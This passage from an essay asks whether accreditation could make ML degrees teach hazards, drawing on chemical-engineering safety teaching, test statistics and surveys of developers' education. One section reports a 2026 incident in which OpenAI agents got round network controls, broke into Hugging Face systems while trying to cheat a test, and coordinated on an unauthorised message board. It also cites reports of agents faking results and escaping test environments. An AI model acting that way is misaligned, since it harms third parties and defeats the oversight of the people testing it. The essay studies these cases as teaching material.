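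It is also hard to say how much the clause changed. Departments could comply by adding a few lectures to an existing course, which a survey that counted courses would have missed. A rise in the number of courses would also be weak evidence, because the explosion itself, the Board's video and report, and new teaching materials all reached lecturers in the same years as the clause. The safest conclusion is that the clause set a minimum. A department that valued its accreditation could no longer leave hazards out entirely, and a lecturer who wanted more time for them could cite the clause in a curriculum meeting.

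The minimum standard for accreditation may not be very high. ABET's *2025 Accreditation Statistics* (2026) gives the results of its latest full reviews, across all disciplines. Of 599 engineering programmes, 543 (about 91 per cent) passed with no further action needed until the next scheduled review. Fifty had to submit a further report, and ABET refused accreditation to three. Of 129 computing programmes, 111 (86 per cent) passed outright, sixteen had to submit a report and none was refused.

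These figures cover every criterion, from laboratories to student advising, so they do not show how often hazards teaching fell short. A high pass rate could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that the process works because departments know the criteria years ahead and can correct problems before ABET decides. Either way, ABET rarely uses its strongest sanction, so a department that covers responsible AI thinly has little reason to fear losing its accreditation.

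### Which departments will take part

ABET accreditation is voluntary in both engineering and computing. Nearly all American engineering programmes have it, and engineers generally accept that a proper department should, but computing departments have mostly regarded it as optional.

Rice University in Houston will open a Master of Artificial Intelligence in the autumn of 2027. In KEDT's *Rice University to offer Master of Artificial Intelligence degree program in 2027* (2026), the chair of the computer science department, Chris Jermaine, said that graduates would be able to work for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The programme has no accreditation of its own. Jermaine said that accreditation was "not necessarily as important" in computing as in other areas of engineering, and that the body which accredits Rice as a whole would look at the degree. Such bodies judge whether a university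 is sound and do not set topics for ML courses.

Rice is not unusual. Carnegie Mellon, which started the first American bachelor's degree in AI in 2018, has ABET accreditation for chemical engineering but not for computer science. Stanford's computer science degree does not have it either. Employers compete for graduates of both departments, so it is difficult to see what either would gain from accreditation. If the most admired departments stay out, the others learn that a good computing department does not need it. In chemical engineering, the strong departments take part, and the weaker ones would look odd if they refused.

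CSAB's *About Computing Accreditation* puts the number of accredited computing programmes at more than 600 across the United States and 25 other countries. ABET accredits nearly 4,900 programmes of all kinds. American universities award a little over 100,000 bachelor's degrees a year in computing and a similar number in engineering, yet ABET's latest reviews covered more than four times as many engineering programmes as computing programmes. The comparison is rough, because the reviews include foreign universities and an engineering faculty usually splits its students among many degrees. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that ABET's computing criteria reach a much smaller share of students than its engineering criteria do.

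Computing accreditation may become more common, because it could help new AI degrees at less famous universities attract students before they have a reputation. The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026) reports that the University of Idaho developed its degree partly because two other universities in the state were starting their own. The department's chair, Steve Wang, said that enrolment in general computer science was falling across the country while specialised degrees continued to grow. Departments competing for students may find ABET's approval worth the paperwork, and their students would then have to learn about responsible AI.

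### The degree's title

Even among accredited departments, few will have to meet the AI criteria, because a degree's title determines which program criteria apply. Wang said in February 2026 that more than thirty institutions offered a bachelor's degree in AI. Most students who learn ML at university are taking degrees with other names, such as computer science, data science, statistics or electrical engineering, and ABET's new list of topics will not apply to those degrees.

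Liwa University in the United Arab Emirates offers a Bachelor of Information Technology with a concentration in AI. According to Gulf News' *A new academic achievement for Liwa University*, ABET accredited the whole degree, including that concentration, under its information technology criteria. Those criteria cover topics from networking to web and mobile systems, but not ML or responsible AI. Liwa did nothing improper, since no AI criteria were in force. But the degree's title would still be "information technology" after the new criteria took effect, so a student could specialise in AI on an accredited degree that didn't have to cover the seventh topic.

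CSAB has said that program criteria depend on a program's name and content, so a reviewer might be able to object to a misleading title. But "computer science" is not a misleading title for a degree with several ML courses, because ML is part of computer science.

The title rule works well in chemical engineering because departments have little choice about the name. Refineries and drug companies advertise for chemical engineers, so a university that renamed its degree to avoid the hazards clause would confuse applicants and employers. ML employers hire people with many kinds of degree, so a department that disliked the AI criteria could teach the same courses under a computer science title and lose little. Competition among Idaho's universities discourages this, since an AI title currently attracts students, but a department can use that title without applying for accreditation.

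ABET accredits no programs above the master's level, so it does not cover the doctorate, which matters more in ML research than in plant engineering.

### A rule for every computing degree

A change to the general criteria would avoid the problem of titles. In July 2026 ABET's computing commission backed such a change, which would affect all accredited computing degrees. These degrees must already teach the "techniques, skills, and tools necessary for computing practice", and the proposal would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence". CSAB says there will be a year of public comment, with a final decision in autumn 2027.

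This would reach far more students than the AI criteria, but the new phrase is part of a requirement on tools, which suggests a different subject. The most natural reading is that a student who has a chatbot write part of a program should check the code, respect confidential data and be honest about where the work came from. These are good habits for people who use AI systems, but safety education is for the people who build them. Chemistry has the same distinction between laboratory safety and process safety. Students learn to wear goggles and label their flasks to protect themselves and others at the bench, whereas process safety concerns the people who live next to the plant. Lecturers had taught laboratory rules for decades before they taught much process safety.

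A department could read the phrase more broadly and teach students how to decide whether to use a model at all in a risky setting. Responsible use of a medical model surely includes knowing when it will fail. But reviewers could not insist on that reading, so the comment period would be the time to ask for clearer wording.

Students must learn to recognise professional responsibilities, which the same package would define as obligations "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". CSAB's definition covers obligations to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, which could include the public whom an AI system might harm. The definition would also give codes such as the ACM's a firmer place in the curriculum, but this seems unlikely to do much alone, because the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of people who had just read it.

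CSAB withdrew the earlier computer science proposal at the same stage, after public comment, and the new phrase could be withdrawn too. It is shorter and requires much less, which may help it to be adopted but also limits what it can achieve.

### Why ABET cannot insist

Accreditors of single professions have power in some fields. *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026) explains that many of them control access to a state licence, as in medicine, and some also control whether a particular kind of programme can receive federal student aid. Engineering and computing students get federal aid through the accreditor of their whole university, so computing students don't lose aid if their department declines ABET's review. They also don't need a licence to write software, so they can still work in the field.

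Medical school accreditors may face more trouble in the next few years. From July 2027, new federal rules will require federally recognised accreditors to prove that they are independent of related trade associations, and will bar them from relying on an association for money, staff or office space. The American Veterinary Medical Association has already announced that it will separate from the council that accredits veterinary schools. The committee that accredits MD programmes may also have to change its arrangements, because the American Medical Association co-sponsors it.

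The rules respond to a long-standing complaint from Republican policymakers that professional associations use accreditors to add unnecessary requirements, which make degrees longer and more expensive. ABET's system of lead societies is open to the same criticism, since AIChE and CSAB draft standards for the degrees that produce their own members. Even if the new rules never affect ABET, it is a bad time to propose a compulsory safety course for ML students. A short clause that adds no credit hours would be easier to defend, and the hazards requirement entered chemical engineering in roughly that way.

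### Computing accreditation in Britain

Britain offers some evidence of what might happen if accreditation became normal in computing. BCS, the British professional body for computing, accredits degrees at many universities, and departments with strong ML groups, such as those at Edinburgh and Imperial College London, have held its accreditation. BCS expects accredited degrees to cover legal, social, ethical and professional issues. Accreditation is voluntary, and although an accredited degree counts towards chartered status, programmers rarely need that status to get a job.

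Well-regarded British departments accept an outside body's requirement to teach ethics even though their graduates do not need a licence, which suggests that the American attitude to accreditation is partly habit. ABET could win over more American departments if a few prominent ones sought accreditation first.

Employers' lack of interest is a bigger difficulty. A 2016 review for the British government, led by the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, examined accreditation because computing graduates had unusually high unemployment. It found that many employers knew little about accreditation and did not look for it when hiring. A British department therefore has some reason to pass the BCS inspection but little reason to teach the ethics material well, because employers are unlikely to notice the difference. Chemical companies must do hazard analysis by law, so they soon find out when a new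 engineer has never learned it.

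## Are the hazards of machine learning too unsettled to teach?

Chemical companies notice when a new engineer has never learned hazard analysis because they largely agree on what a competent engineer would do. People who build ML systems have no comparable agreement. A sceptic could say that this alone rules out a compulsory safety course, since nobody can fairly examine students when experts would mark their answers differently. Comparing an exam problem from each field is a good way to test this claim.

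### A reactor loses its cooling

A reactor holds a batch of chemicals whose reaction releases 400 kJ of heat per kilogram of mixture. The mixture's heat capacity is 2 kJ/(kg K), so warming one kilogram by 1°C takes 2 kJ. How hot does the batch get if the cooling fails?

In the worst case, all the heat goes into warming the mixture. The temperature rise is the heat released divided by the heat capacity, 400 / 2 = 200 K, so a batch running at 40 °C would reach 240 °C. The numbers are realistic. A lecture at Masaryk University (2020) gives heat capacities of about 1.8 for organic solvents and 4.2 for water.

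The student can then look up whether a rise of 200 K is dangerous. Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, a lecture on the methods he developed in the Swiss chemical industry, rates the severity of a rise as low below 50 K if no pressure builds up, medium from 50 to 200 K and high above 200 K. He rates probability by how long the uncooled mixture would take to reach its fastest rate of reaction, because a slow runaway gives operators time to step in. Prach and Zhao, in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student project at Purdue University, set out the decisions that follow from combining the two scales.

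| Temperature rise | 24 hours or more to runaway | 8 to 24 hours | 8 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 K, no pressure | No measures | No measures | No measures |
| 50 to 200 K | Technical measures | Technical measures | Redesign |
| Over 200 K | Technical measures | Redesign | Redesign |

The batch in the problem is exactly on the line between medium and high severity. An error of 5 per cent in measuring the heat would put the true rise anywhere from 190 to 210 K, so a careful student treats it as high. If the runaway would take twelve hours, medium severity would require technical measures such as backup cooling, but high severity would require redesigning the process. One way is to feed in an ingredient slowly, so that most of it reacts on arrival. If no more than 30 per cent is ever unreacted, a cooling failure releases at most 120 kJ per kilogram and warms the batch by at most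 60 K.

The student must also check that the warmer mixture would not start to decompose, which can release far more heat. In Stoessel's example of a 2,500 kg batch in acetone at 40 °C, slow feeding limits the worst-case temperature to 81 °C, well below the 130 °C at which decomposition would take a day to run away. But acetone boils at 56 °C, and Stoessel calculates that the failure would drive off about 200 kg of flammable vapour, so the student must also check that the condenser can handle it.

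Examiners would largely agree on how to mark these steps, and the danger in at least one real disaster, the explosion at T2 Laboratories, would have shown up under this method. Prach and Zhao applied the method to that explosion and calculated that a loss of cooling could heat the batch to 390 °F (199 °C), 10 °F above the threshold for decomposition. That puts the batch in the worst of Stoessel's five classes, for which he advises reworking the process or installing emergency measures.

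This knowledge was not always so easy to use. According to Stoessel, a typical safety report before 1992 stated that a decomposition with an energy of 500 J/g released 10 W/kg at 150 °C, and left the reader to work out whether that mattered. After three incidents in 1992, he concluded that safety laboratories understood the hazards but the people developing processes and running plants needed the knowledge too. He restates the example by saying that the decomposition can heat the mixture by 250 °C and cause a severe explosion within an hour. Specialists made the subject teachable by deliberately simplifying it. However, the physics they simplified was settled, and it is less clear what ML specialists could simplify.

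### A model passes 300 tests

A developer runs 300 independent tests on a model and sees no harmful behaviour. How often might the model misbehave in use?

Let p be the probability of harmful behaviour on any one test. The chance that all 300 tests come out clean is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.00994. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, statisticians can use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n clean tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

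The tests set only an upper limit on the error rate, and a weak one for a popular product. A model that answers a million requests a day could misbehave 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the tests. A developer would need about three billion tests without an error to support a claim of one error in a billion, the baseline for safety-critical systems that the National Academies committee cited.

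The arithmetic is as reliable as the reactor calculation, but it holds only under certain conditions. The tests must be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to a single test. The developer must also not keep changing the model until it passes the same 300 tests. Choosing among many candidates requires more tests. A single rule for accepting a classifier's answers needs 59 cases without an error to show an error rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classification study, divided its 5 per cent allowance for a false assurance by 315 to cover all its comparisons, and so needed 171 such cases.

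Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance, and they may not know what kinds of failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) addresses both problems by adapting a statistical method that can also estimate the chance that the next animal observed belongs to an unrecorded species. As testing proceeds, the procedure updates an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop, and on records of real coding agents it was tighter than the standard estimates.

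This partly answers the complaint that ML hazards are too little known to teach, because a student can make rigorous claims about failures that no list includes. But someone still has to decide which outputs count as failures. The tests must also come from the same population as real use, or the developer must know how the two differ. The last condition also applies to the rule of three and is the hardest to meet.

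### Why use stops resembling the tests

Sometimes the tests leave a situation out. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot warning system designed to miss about 5 per cent of dangerous cases. When a quarter or half of the robot's recorded journeys began in the upper part of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent even after the researchers changed how often the robot started there. When none of the recorded journeys began there, the miss rate rose as such starts became more common. Leaving a situation out of the data can therefore do more harm than including it in the wrong proportion. This is a problem for general-purpose models, because people keep using them in new situations.

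Some users also look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 300 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online.

A system can also change the conditions it operates in. Electricity grid operators must ensure that the grid can keep running after the loss of any one component. Checking every possible loss takes time, so engineers have proposed using an ML model to select which checks to skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) explains that a record of good selections is not enough, because the controller that relies on the model moves the grid into operating states that differ from those in the record. It proposes checking a fresh sample of the skipped cases under current conditions.

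Unlike a chemical reactor, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a marking scheme that they had read about online and that OpenAI was not using.

Developers may not notice when conditions change. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the accuracy of a filter that screens a chatbot's messages can fall from 95 to 80 per cent without triggering an error, because the correct answers needed to check its decisions arrive days or weeks later, if at all.

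Chemical engineers know that a long safe record can mislead. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes a British dye factory that ran one process for many years without trouble. In 1996 a batch overheated, the operators cooled it below its normal range and resumed feeding, and the reactor exploded. The years of safe batches were little evidence of how a batch would behave outside its normal temperature range.

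Even when chemical engineers have no past experience with a mixture, they can estimate its danger, because the total heat it can release limits how hot it can get, whatever starts the reaction. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for a general-purpose model. The damage a model can do depends on what software it can reach, who is using it and for what purpose. A table of ML hazards could list past failures, but developers could not use it to decide from a measurement of a model whether to release or redesign it.

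### Disagreement over what to teach

The reactor problem also depends on agreement about what counts as harm, since everyone wants to avoid an explosion. AI safety lacks that agreement. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They defend the broadest view, that it covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias, invasions of privacy and economic harm. They argue that in practice many researchers and organisations take safety to be about catastrophes from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

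The choice influences what researchers read and whom governments consult, and it would also determine what a course covers. A lecturer who thinks mainly about catastrophe might spend a term on loss of control, while one who starts from present harms might spend it on discrimination in lending. Engineering does not offer a neutral definition either. The National Academies committee adopted an engineering standard that defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment, which leaves out most of what fairness researchers study.

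In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle the matter by reviewing 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorting the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors in the data and unusual inputs. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system would accept correction. They concluded that the field includes much practical work on current systems and should not be defined by existential risk.

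The review's method probably biased its results toward conventional ML work. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and robustness to noise is a standard ML topic. The search stopped in November 2023 and left out most of the company reports and online discussions in which people debate loss of control. The review did, however, exclude papers that gave no clear safety motivation. It is good evidence that a lecturer could fill a course with technical work that few people would call speculative, but it cannot show which hazards matter most.

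Experts who agree on the topic can still disagree widely about the size of the danger. In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the developer Anthropic. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real work than such forecasts imply. Chemical engineers dispute details of reaction hazards, but they do not differ this much on whether a plant is in immediate danger.

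The measurements that might settle such disputes also go out of date. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. METR introduced it in March 2025. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' results by up to 20 per cent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

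In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that moves from three minutes to thirty has therefore improved much less than one that moves from thirty minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A student who started a degree in September 2025 would have seen the correction, the warning, the reanalysis and the new tasks before finishing the third semester.

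Together, these points make a strong case against a compulsory course. A committee would have to choose a definition of safety that half the field rejects, and approve measures that might be out of date before its first students graduated. Graduates could also make worse decisions than people with no training. An engineer who remembers that 300 clean tests mean a 1 per cent failure rate, but has forgotten the conditions under which this holds, may release a product that a more nervous colleague would have held back.

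The disagreements matter less for some topics than for others. Lifland and Naam disagree about where AI is heading, but students can learn why a clean test can mislead even if both are wrong. The time horizon measures what models can do, which bears on how dangerous they might be, but it does not measure harm. Fithian's criticism of it is also good teaching material because it shows students how to ask what a number means before they rely on it.

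### A documented accident

Some ML hazards are no longer matters of opinion. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' part in it on 21 July. The most direct explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

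A lecturer would have plenty of public material to use. Besides Hugging Face's account, there is a 37-page technical report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the independent groups METR and Redwood Research, both published on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes both documents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a shorter summary that students could read before a class.

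The summary contains several lessons that do not depend on the technical details of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods. Students could discuss whether the designers should have given the agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, and why designers should expect agents that are rewarded for right answers to look for shortcuts.

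Students could also study how OpenAI handled the early signs. In late May, one internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the leaders dealing with a related security problem did not know about the board or understand how much it mattered, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Stoessel identified a similar weakness in 1992, when safety laboratories held knowledge that production staff also needed.

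Chemical engineers already teach the accident before the theory. *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (Salim and Sharratt, 2019) begins with the 1976 toxic release near Seveso, Italy, which happened after operators stopped a batch before its last step because the law required the plant to close for the weekend. It then covers the calculations and Stoessel's classes. An ML lecturer could start with the Hugging Face case and then teach the conditions behind the rule of three.

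The published record has weaknesses that a lecturer would have to explain. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, although its own timeline begins in May. According to the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. After T2, by contrast, the Chemical Safety Board chose its own questions, including the one about the engineers' education. OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, model training and incident response, but has no separate part on staff training.

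Experts are also still making sense of the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A textbook written a year earlier would probably not have prepared students for an attack that surprised someone who studies these risks. But students taught from a single case may learn to guard only against the last accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst of these with access to the models and their training data. Such investigations would give lecturers a far better set of cases.

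### Medicine changes its mind too

Medical schools teach a lot of material that later turns out to be wrong. Until around 1990 many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Studies then linked that position to sudden infant death. American paediatricians reversed the advice in 1992 without concluding that infant care was too unsettled to teach, and over the following decade the death rate fell by about half.

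Even the Institute of Medicine's estimate of deaths from medical error, which launched the patient safety movement, was open to dispute. It relied on reviewers who read patients' records and judged whether errors had caused the harm. In a 2001 study of deaths in American veterans' hospitals, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer showed that reviewers often disagreed about which deaths better care would have prevented. That did not undermine the case for training, because young doctors should check a patient's identity before operating whatever the exact number of deaths.

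The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors could settle how babies should sleep by counting deaths, and they have journals, national guidelines and compulsory continuing education to spread the new answer. ML developers often lack a count of harms, and nobody requires them to retrain. Medicine also had decades to revise its advice, while METR warned about its own measure only fourteen months after introducing it. Medicine shows that a field can require a subject and keep correcting it, but teachers would have to correct an ML course more often and with less evidence.

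### Methods that need no list

A course can avoid some of this revision by teaching students how to find hazards. The National Academies committee describes the core of safety engineering as identifying the harms a system could cause, judging how likely and how severe each one is, and changing the design until the risk is tolerable. The committee wants regulators, companies and the public to help engineers decide what is tolerable, and notes that the answer depends on the setting and differs, for example, between military and commercial aircraft. Students could therefore learn the method while their lecturers still disagree about which harms matter most.

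System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one method that suits software. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every instruction that passes between the parts, they ask what would happen if it did not come, came when it should not, came at the wrong time or lasted the wrong length of time, and then they look for causes.

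A model that tells nurses which emergency patients need a doctor first might raise no alert for a patient with a heart attack, or raise so many alerts that nurses ignore them. It might also raise the right alert after the patient has given up and gone home. Only some of the causes of these failures lie in the model. A student who tested only the model's accuracy would miss the ignored alerts, but with STPA the student could find this problem without having read about it beforehand.

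The evidence that these methods work on ML is encouraging but limited. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about STPA and an older method that lists the ways each component can fail. They concluded that both could give structure to work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the industry. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of a hypothetical AI deployment, and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Neither study measured whether using the methods led to safer products.

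Hazard analysis has the same difficulty as the rule of three. In many industries, engineers collect their evidence in a safety case, a document arguing that the safeguards will work in the conditions they expect. The committee notes that this approach succeeds only if the system operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered. The car industry's ISO 21448 standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a vehicle meets a situation beyond its abilities, which is close to how ML systems usually fail. The standard helps most when engineers can restrict where the vehicle drives, but a chatbot's conversations are harder to restrict.

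For now, the grid proposal may be the best model for teaching. Its engineers kept the old safety rule, treated the ML component as unreliable and built a check around it. The National Academies committee presented its own proposals on design, testing and evaluation as a research agenda, and the methods are still unfinished. A lecturer can teach them as the best available practice but cannot promise they are sufficient.

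### What a course could examine today

An examiner could set a question on the rule of three and mark it as strictly as the reactor problem. A better question would be what the result means, and the examiner could use a real claim to test this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time.

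A good student would first ask how many cases there were. Thirty cases without a failure would support an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the failure rate, and 3,000 would support 0.1 per cent. The student would then ask whether the cases were independent and resembled the work that customers would give the model. The best students would notice that OpenAI built the test after learning how its models had failed. Passing it is good evidence about that kind of failure but weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has seen.

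A longer question could describe a system, such as the hospital model, and ask for a hazard analysis. There would be no single correct answer, but examiners could agree, for example, on whether the student considered the nurses as well as the software, or proposed a safeguard that would still work if the model were wrong. Another question could give students the OpenAI summary and ask which of the early signs should have stopped the tests, and who needed to know about them. Students could also write an essay on the scope of AI safety, as long as examiners marked the argument and not the side taken.

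Examiners cannot fairly mark a student's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because Lifland and Naam disagree so widely about it. They also cannot fairly expect a definite answer on whether a general-purpose model is safe to release, as they can for the reactor, because there is no agreed threshold to apply.

This is less than a chemical engineering student can do, but it may be enough for an accreditation rule. ABET's hazards clause for chemical engineering names no particular hazard, so lecturers can change their examples without a rule change. A similar clause for ML would still apply when METR replaced its tasks.

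Lecturers would have to write and revise much of the material themselves. A lecturer in a reluctant department would be tempted to set the part that is easiest to mark, dividing three by the number of tests, and to skip the conditions under which the answer is worthless.

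## Do the people who build machine-learning systems take degrees?

An accreditation rule affects only people who take the training it covers. Nearly every American doctor does, because even those with foreign medical degrees usually need an accredited American residency to get a licence. Most chemical engineers take an accredited degree because employers expect one. Surveys of programmers suggest that most people who build ML systems also take a degree, although a common objection to copying these fields is that they often don't. However, many study a subject other than computing or attend a department that no computing accreditor reviews.

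An accreditation rule does not cover these people, for different reasons. No accreditor oversees how a self-taught programmer learns. A physicist who moved into ML may have had an excellent education, but ABET's computing criteria did not apply to it. A computer scientist from Stanford may have taken every relevant course, but ABET had no say in whether the department covered hazards. If every computing department sought ABET's approval, the rule would cover the computer scientist but not the other two.

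### Developers who build on existing models

The largest group of practitioners is probably software developers who build on another company's model, for instance by adding a chatbot to a shop's website. In the *2024 Developer Survey* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46 per cent of professional developers had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 28 per cent had a master's, and 4 per cent had a professional degree, a category that includes doctorates. In total, about 78 per cent were graduates. Among all respondents, including students and hobbyists, 66 per cent had a bachelor's or master's degree but only 49 per cent had learned to code at school, so some graduates had not learned to code there.

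Two surveys of web developers also asked whether the degree was in a related subject. State of JS asked JavaScript programmers in 2025, and State of CSS's *Demographics* (2026) gives the answers of people who use CSS, the language that controls how web pages look.

| Survey | Degree in a related field | Degree in another field | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of JS, 2025 (10,545 answers) | 57% | 19% | 23% |
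| State of CSS, 2026 (3,589 answers) | 54% | 22% | 25% |

The objection therefore applies to about a quarter of these developers, and nearly as many have an unrelated degree. People with unrelated degrees may still have learned about hazards. A chemical engineer who became a web developer would probably count the degree as unrelated, but may have learned more about hazard analysis than most computer scientists.

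The figures are rough. Respondents decided for themselves what "related" meant, and the CSS survey attracts designers, some of whom may have been thinking of a design degree. Our World in Data cautions in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and are not a random sample. The same is true of the other two surveys. In 2026 Stack Overflow stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so its newer results are harder to compare with older ones.

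### ML engineers in other companies

Banks, hospitals and manufacturers employ their own ML engineers, who train models or adapt existing ones. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes these engineers from staff who only use AI tools. It defines an AI development job as one that needs specialised knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. The researchers trained a classifier to find such jobs in American postings from January 2010 to February 2026. The definition depends on what people do, not what they studied. Sharma's licensing board would need a similar definition to decide who counts as an AI engineer.

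There is less evidence about ML engineers' degrees, because the headline results of the large surveys do not separate them from other programmers. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), the number of people earning AI-relevant degrees in the United States rose significantly over the previous decade, mainly at bachelor's and master's level. New ML engineers are therefore probably at least as likely as other developers to have a degree.

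Companies also fill ML jobs with their own employees. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026), a study for the Linux Foundation, put understaffing in AI at 47 per cent and recommended training existing staff. A company that follows this advice may turn a database administrator into an ML engineer. The administrator may have no degree, or one from fifteen years ago that changes to the criteria for new students cannot affect.

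### Researchers at frontier developers

Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. On its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no ML experience before they joined, and "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". The first two groups may overlap, since a physicist with a doctorate may have had no ML experience. The company wants to encourage unusual applicants and gives no number for "plenty".

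Anthropic's degree requirements vary by role. For one research job in model development, it asked for a master's or doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related field. In 2024 it told applicants for a research engineering job that they did not need formal educational credentials. Its general requirement for full-time jobs is a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". A degree helps, but a determined applicant can get in without one. None of these requirements mentions accreditation.

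Public information about OpenAI's staff is weaker. Briefly's *New ranking* describes a chart based on online professional profiles, in which Stanford supplied the most employees, followed by Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. The chart covers all employees, and many people at such companies do not build models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs made up 28 per cent of OpenAI's open positions and 31 per cent of Anthropic's. If the ranking is roughly right for researchers, many of them studied in departments, such as those at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, whose computer science degrees ABET does not accredit.

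ABET also does not accredit doctorates, so it has no influence over the doctoral training of half of Anthropic's technical staff. It may not have influenced their first degrees either. The White House report found that nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates at American universities went to people who were not US citizens, many of whom presumably took their first degrees abroad. Frontier researchers are probably the best educated of the four groups, but an American accreditation rule would miss many of them.

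### Hobbyists and contributors to open models

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model, retrain it and publish the result. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who do this. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of computer science learners by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Over the previous year, 77 per cent had studied on their own and 51 per cent at a formal institution. Since 54 per cent of the formal students also studied on their own, about half of all learners had studied only on their own. Some of them may well have degrees in other subjects.

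Self-taught learners increasingly rely on AI. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 64 per cent of developers used AI to learn, up from 44 per cent in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2024. A hobbyist may hear about a hazard only if it comes up in a chatbot's answer.

### How far would a rule reach?

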